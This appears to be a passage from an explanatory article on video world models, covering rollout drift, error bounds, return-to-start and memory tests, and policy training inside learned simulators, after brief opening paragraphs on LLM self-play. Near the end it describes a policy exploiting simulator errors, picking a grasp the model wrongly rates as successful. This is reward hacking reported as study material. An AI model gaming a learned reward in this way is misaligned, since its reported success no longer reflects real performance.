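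Testing models on unrelated tasks after self-play could show whether more than their style had changed. Several models responded safely to more harmful requests after self-play, and the increase was larger after spiritual conversations. However, the spiritual conversations came mostly from different models than the others did, and harmful requests to DeepSeek also succeeded less often after an arithmetic conversation. Lopez-Sola and colleagues therefore suggest that much of the effect may come from a long, stable conversation, whatever its subject.

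A habit acquired in training explains more of the evidence than a hidden belief does, especially the change of favourite subject from one Claude model to the next. Anthropic said it did not train the behaviour intentionally, but rewarding warmth, curiosity and agreement in ordinary chats could have produced it anyway. A model could also have both the habit and the belief, and transcripts alone aren't enough to tell them apart. When Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 its own transcripts and asked for an interpretation, the model described them with wonder and saw them as joyful, but the same training shaped both the transcripts and its description of them.

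## Video world models run on their own predictions

Video world models continue from their own output, as language models do in self-play. A video sometimes has a known correct next frame, though, while a conversation has no single correct next message. For example, someone who steps forward in an empty room and then steps back should see the original view again.

### The prediction loop

A video world model is a world model in the narrow sense. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, write one step of its prediction as

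oₜ₊₁ ~ p(oₜ₊₁ | Hₜ, aₜ, cₜ)

where oₜ₊₁ is the next frame, Hₜ is the history of frames and actions, aₜ is the current action and cₜ is any extra instruction, such as text. The symbol ~ means that the program draws one sample from the predicted distribution.

Suppose a user supplies a photograph of a street and presses the "forward" key. An encoder compresses the photograph into a smaller array of numbers. In most current systems, a diffusion model then produces an array for the next few frames, guided by the photograph and the key press. A decoder turns that array into pictures. In a process called a rollout, the program repeatedly adds the new frames to the history, and the model predicts the next ones from them.

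The photograph is the only real observation in the rollout. After one minute at 16 frames per second, the model has generated 960 frames. The history usually has a maximum length, so the photograph may eventually drop out of the input.

Training often uses real footage as the history, a method called teacher forcing, so the model gets little practice continuing from a slightly wrong frame, which it must do in a rollout. Hong, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, list the typical results as rapid loss of quality, oversaturated colour and pictures that stop moving. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions*, add that characters can slowly change appearance and that objects sometimes pass through each other.

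### A bound on rollout error

Suppose each step adds a new error of at most e and multiplies the existing error by at most L. Starting from an accurate frame, the error is at most e after one step, e + Le after two and e + Le + L²e after three. After T steps, it is at most

e(L^T − 1) / (L − 1)

or eT if L = 1. The table gives the bound for e = 0.01.

| L | 10 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
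| 1.05 | 0.13 | 26 | 3,458 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

After ten steps the three cases are hard to tell apart, so a short test is weak evidence of how large the error will get in a long rollout. When L is below 1, the error never exceeds e / (1 − L), which is 0.2 here.

The bound assumes every error pushes in the same direction, so real models can do better. With L = 1 and errors in independent random directions, the errors would partly cancel, and the typical total after 100 steps would be 0.01 × √100 = 0.1 instead of 1.0. Pixel values also have limits, so an error of 3,458 can't occur.

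They can also do worse than we would calculate from e and L measured on ordinary footage. As a rollout drifts, its frames become less like the training data, and both e and L may rise.

Some evidence suggests that the errors don't cancel. *LongForcing* (2026) examined 20 videos from a model trained on rollouts of 81 frames. Late in the videos, the channels of the compressed picture had shifted in a similar direction from one video to the next, which would let small changes in colour add up.

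The same paper derives a related bound on the probability that a video has visibly degraded. Suppose that in each block of frames, a good video degrades with probability at most A, and a degraded one recovers with probability at least η. If the video starts out good, the probability that it is degraded after j blocks is at most

(A/η) [1 − (1 − η)ʲ]

This is the earlier bound with e = A and L = 1 − η. With A = 0.01 and η = 0.05, the probability of degradation never exceeds 20%. If degraded videos never recovered, a 1% risk per block would leave 63% of videos degraded after 100 blocks. Recovery therefore matters as much as avoiding errors, but a trained model is not guaranteed to meet these conditions.

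A model can also recover in appearance only. If it makes each strange frame look more like a typical street, the colours and textures may stay good indefinitely while the buildings turn into different ones. L would then be below 1 for picture quality but not for the layout of the street.

### Training against drift

Developers can reduce drift by training a model on its own rollouts, the videos it generates from its own earlier frames. In the approach that *LongForcing* extends, a teacher model scores these rollouts, but they usually last only about five seconds, so the scores can't reflect failures that first appear later. *LongForcing* therefore lengthens the scored rollouts from 81 frames to 321, or about 20 seconds.

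The average drift score of 59-second videos fell from 67.5 to 31.9. In a blind comparison, 20 people preferred the longer-trained model's videos 72.0% of the time and the other model's 16.2%. But the benefit did not grow steadily with training length. On 60-second interactive rollouts, the score for following commands fell from 64.4 with 81 frames of training to 56.2 with 161, then rose to 83.4 with 241 and 88.3 with 321.

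*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which generates robot videos, keeps the first real frame in the input throughout the rollout. During training, it also adds mild noise to the other frames in the history so that the model learns to continue from imperfect pictures.

Some developers now show rollouts that last an hour or more. Gao and colleagues ran their model, LingBot-World-Infinity, for 60 minutes and report no visible decay. *LongForcing* includes snapshots from rollouts of up to 24 hours. Both demonstrations present frames from a few runs and do not measure drift over the full period.

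Other researchers found that LingBot-World-Infinity, also called LingBot-World v2, does drift. In Gu, Yuan and colleagues' *WorldCycle* (2026), the sky in its video turned an unnaturally strong blue within 381 frames. In *LongForcing*'s ten-minute comparisons, it produced oversaturated colours and repetitive textures, and its characters changed appearance. Different settings may explain part of the disagreement. The hour-long session also covered 20 scenarios, and moving to a new scene could hide slow changes in the old one. Visual stability has improved, but one stable hour-long session doesn't establish how often a model remains stable for that long.

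### Return-to-start tests

Gu and colleagues tested whether the generated frames show a stable scene by designing 47 camera routes that should end where they start. Some routes go out and back along the same path, while others follow a loop. They applied the routes to 380 starting images and used a separate program to match points in the first and last frames. The return error measures how far those points moved, so zero is perfect.

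The table gives results for videos of 125 frames. WorldCompass and WorldCycle are versions of WorldPlay with further training.

| Model | Return error | Accuracy in following actions | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-World v2 | 0.198 | 0.464 | 12.11 |
| WorldPlay | 0.076 | 0.635 | 9.66 |
| WorldCompass | 0.038 | 0.829 | 11.06 |
| WorldCycle | 0.026 | 0.833 | 11.24 |

LingBot-World v2 had the best image quality and the worst return error. An image-quality score can't detect that a house has moved, because the house may look equally good in both places.

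VBench, a common set of video-quality measures, also captured little of the difference. WorldCycle's return error was about a third of WorldPlay's, but the subject consistency score rose only from 0.950 to 0.968, and motion smoothness stayed at 0.985.

WorldCycle's extra training rewards the model when frames on the way back match those on the way out. On a route with ten steps in each direction, for example, frame 3 should match frame 17. This shows where the paths diverge more precisely than comparing only the first and last frames. A second reward compares repeated trips round the same route. The training also rewards image quality and action-following, using the same kinds of scores that appear in the table, which makes the gains in those columns less surprising.

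Combined movements, such as walking forward while turning, were much harder. WorldPlay's accuracy fell from 0.635 to 0.136, while WorldCycle reached 0.553. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of such movements in the training videos. But Hong and colleagues report that real footage often combines walking and turning, so the shortage may be of videos with suitable action labels.

The results for 381 frames are difficult to interpret. Accuracy fell to 0.073 for WorldPlay, 0.033 for LingBot and 0.095 for WorldCycle, although all three had scored slightly higher at 253 frames than at 125. The routes or the measuring program could partly explain such a sudden drop in all three models. WorldCycle still had a lower return error than WorldPlay, but a camera that doesn't follow its commands and barely moves will also finish near its starting point.

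### Separating the scene from the camera

A model can fail a return-to-start test even if its scene is perfectly stable. If "forward" moves the camera one metre and "back" moves it 0.8 metres, ten steps each way leave the camera two metres from the start, where the same room should look different. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) report in *StrideWorld* that opposite commands do not cancel in many current models, so they test the scene and the camera separately.

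The researchers began with 140 views in which they knew the distance to each visible surface, and chose points on those surfaces. A tracking program followed the points through the generated video. The researchers used half of the points to work out where the camera was, then checked whether the other half appeared where a camera in that position would see them. If those points appeared elsewhere, the scene had changed shape.

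Across 54,600 videos generated by 15 open models, all but one model deformed the scene as the camera moved. In the worst case, points in the scene were 7.3 times as far out of place as in a rigid computer-generated scene filmed along the same path.

Many earlier tests reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from the generated frames and check the frames against that reconstruction. If a wall bends gradually, the reconstruction can bend with it, so the check can miss the deformation. One such measure detected deformation in only three of the 15 models. The reference used in a test needs to be independent of the video being tested.

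Tests of camera movement have the same problem. Many rescale the camera's path to fit the commanded path, which can hide a change in speed. Wang and colleagues instead measured how far each command moved the camera over the first four steps and used this "stride" to predict later positions. In rendered test videos where the speed increased by half, the rescaled measure flagged 43% of the videos and the stride measure 94%, at the same false-alarm rate.

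Most models kept a steady pace when the researchers held down one command. On routes with mixed commands, several models often stalled, and most completed routes ended away from the predicted position. Further training on only 112 rendered clips removed most of the stalls in two models, so much of this failure probably came from the training data. Models that preserved the scene well weren't necessarily good at combining commands.

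### Memory and regeneration

StrideWorld keeps the original surfaces in view, so it does not test what happens when the camera looks away for a long time. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their model's most fundamental limitation is that a place no longer in its history tends to be "regenerated rather than recalled" when the camera returns.

Suppose a video shows a red door at the end of a corridor, and the camera then turns away for so long that every frame showing the door drops out of the model's input. When the camera turns back, the model has only the rest of the corridor to work from, so it draws a door that would be typical there, perhaps a blue one. The training-average reading explains this result, as it does for the missing bus picture. Because the model samples from the likely doors, the new door can be sharp and convincing.

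Short training windows do little to keep long videos consistent. *LongForcing* proves that two models can produce identical distributions of short clips without ever producing the same long video. Suppose a video shows a door, then a corridor, then the door again, and the door is equally likely to start red or blue. In one model's videos the door keeps its colour, and in the other's it always switches to the other colour. Any clip of two neighbouring parts is equally likely under either model, so only the full video shows the difference. Training on 20-second rollouts likewise can't penalise a model for changing a place that the camera left five minutes ago.

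The training objective doesn't require a lasting record either. *Programmable World Model* (2026) points out that this objective mainly rewards plausible pictures, so facts about objects may exist only implicitly in the recent frames. Hong and colleagues note that real footage seldom returns to earlier places, so a model gets few examples where remembering them would help. They therefore trained RELIC on 350 computer-generated scenes with routes that often revisit the same locations.

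RELIC stores a compressed version of every past frame with the camera's position and direction, so the model can use those frames when the camera returns to a viewpoint. However, it generates videos of only up to 20 seconds. Gao and colleagues explain that longer videos are hard to generate because memory requires more computing resources as the rollout gets longer, while the available resources stay fixed.

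*Programmable World Model* avoids the problem by keeping the state in a separate program. That program would record that the door is red, and the video model would only draw it. The system then has a persistent state, so its consistency is no longer evidence that the video model learned one.

Reproducing the old picture isn't always right, because things can change while out of view. If someone leaves a burning candle and returns an hour later, the candle should be shorter. Return-to-start tests cannot cover this case, because no action reverses the burning. Liu and colleagues note that in most models, only the visible part of the world changes. For a stationary object, a good memory test would keep the camera away until the object had left the model's history, work out the camera's position on its return, and compare the object with its first appearance from the same angle.

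### Unfamiliar scenes and uninformative actions

A video world model can distort even the first real image, before it predicts any new frames. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks, including games and robot control. When this model receives a maze it has not seen before, its encoder and decoder can reproduce the player and the goal in the correct places but replace the walls with those of a maze from training. The whole rollout then takes place in the wrong maze.

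Here the model is closer to supplying structured content itself than to reverting to the optimal constant solution, which would be an average of all the training mazes and look like a blur. This example alone doesn't show how often this happens.

Hansen and Wang also shuffle the actions between examples and measure the change in prediction error. If the error hardly rises, the model wasn't using the actions and was predicting whatever usually happens next. A robot policy that performs its default task when the instruction is empty behaves similarly.

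A more direct test would give no movement command. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) includes "idle" among its nine actions. During that action, the camera should stay still while objects that move on their own, such as passing cars, keep moving. A frozen picture would be correct only if nothing in the scene moves on its own, as in an empty room.

A video world model's prediction can follow the commanded action and still be wrong. For example, it may show a robot arm moving left as commanded while the cup beside it disappears. *MEND* (2026) tried to detect wrong predictions by checking whether they matched the action. This check scored 0.490, about the same as chance, because even the wrong predictions generally matched the action. A score based on whether the new state was plausible after the old one reached 0.801.

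Hansen and Wang found that errors were most common in situations with few training examples. They propose three warning signs: the predicted frame changes when the program decodes and re-encodes it, the prediction keeps changing as the model removes noise, or different random seeds lead to different results. On about 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, all three tracked the actual error. But these signs may not reveal a consistent mistake. If the model always replaces an unfamiliar maze with the same familiar one, different seeds will give the same result, and re-encoding may barely change the frame.

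### Agents trained inside a learned model

Errors in a world model become more serious when another system learns from its rollouts. Jiang and colleagues used a video model as a simulator for training robot policies. In one example, the video model predicted that a robot would pick up an object, but the real robot failed when it performed the same actions. Training on the predicted video would reward the policy for that failed grasp.

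Suppose one grasp succeeds 60% of the time both in reality and in the model, while another succeeds 20% of the time in reality but 90% in the model. A policy trained only inside the model will choose the second grasp, so its predicted success rate rises from 60% to 90% while its real one falls to 20%. Training selects whatever earns the most reward in the model, even where the model is wrong, much as activation maximisation selects whatever pixels excite a unit most. As the policy changes, its actions also move further from those in the world model's training data, which can create new errors.

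WoVR also reduces this problem by starting some rollouts near a critical moment, such as just before a failed grasp, so fewer prediction errors build up before the robot acts. It reduces it further by collecting new data with the improved policy and retraining the world model on that data. Each method in the table used 2,500 robot trajectories per set of tasks from the LIBERO simulator and started from a policy trained on one demonstration per task.

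| Training method | Average success, four task sets | Success on the long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.5% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning in LIBERO | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| WMPO, an earlier world-model method | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% |

An imperfect world model can be useful for training, since WoVR did better than direct practice with the same number of trajectories. WMPO did not improve on the long tasks, which is consistent with growing rollout errors. But WoVR also used a larger video model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from keeping the policy from exploiting errors.

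Hansen and Wang use this tendency by rewarding an agent for finding actions that lead to situations where the warning signs are strong. The agent then carries out the actions it found in the real environment, and the results become new training data. With as few as 50 of these trajectories, they adapted their world model to environments it had never been trained on.
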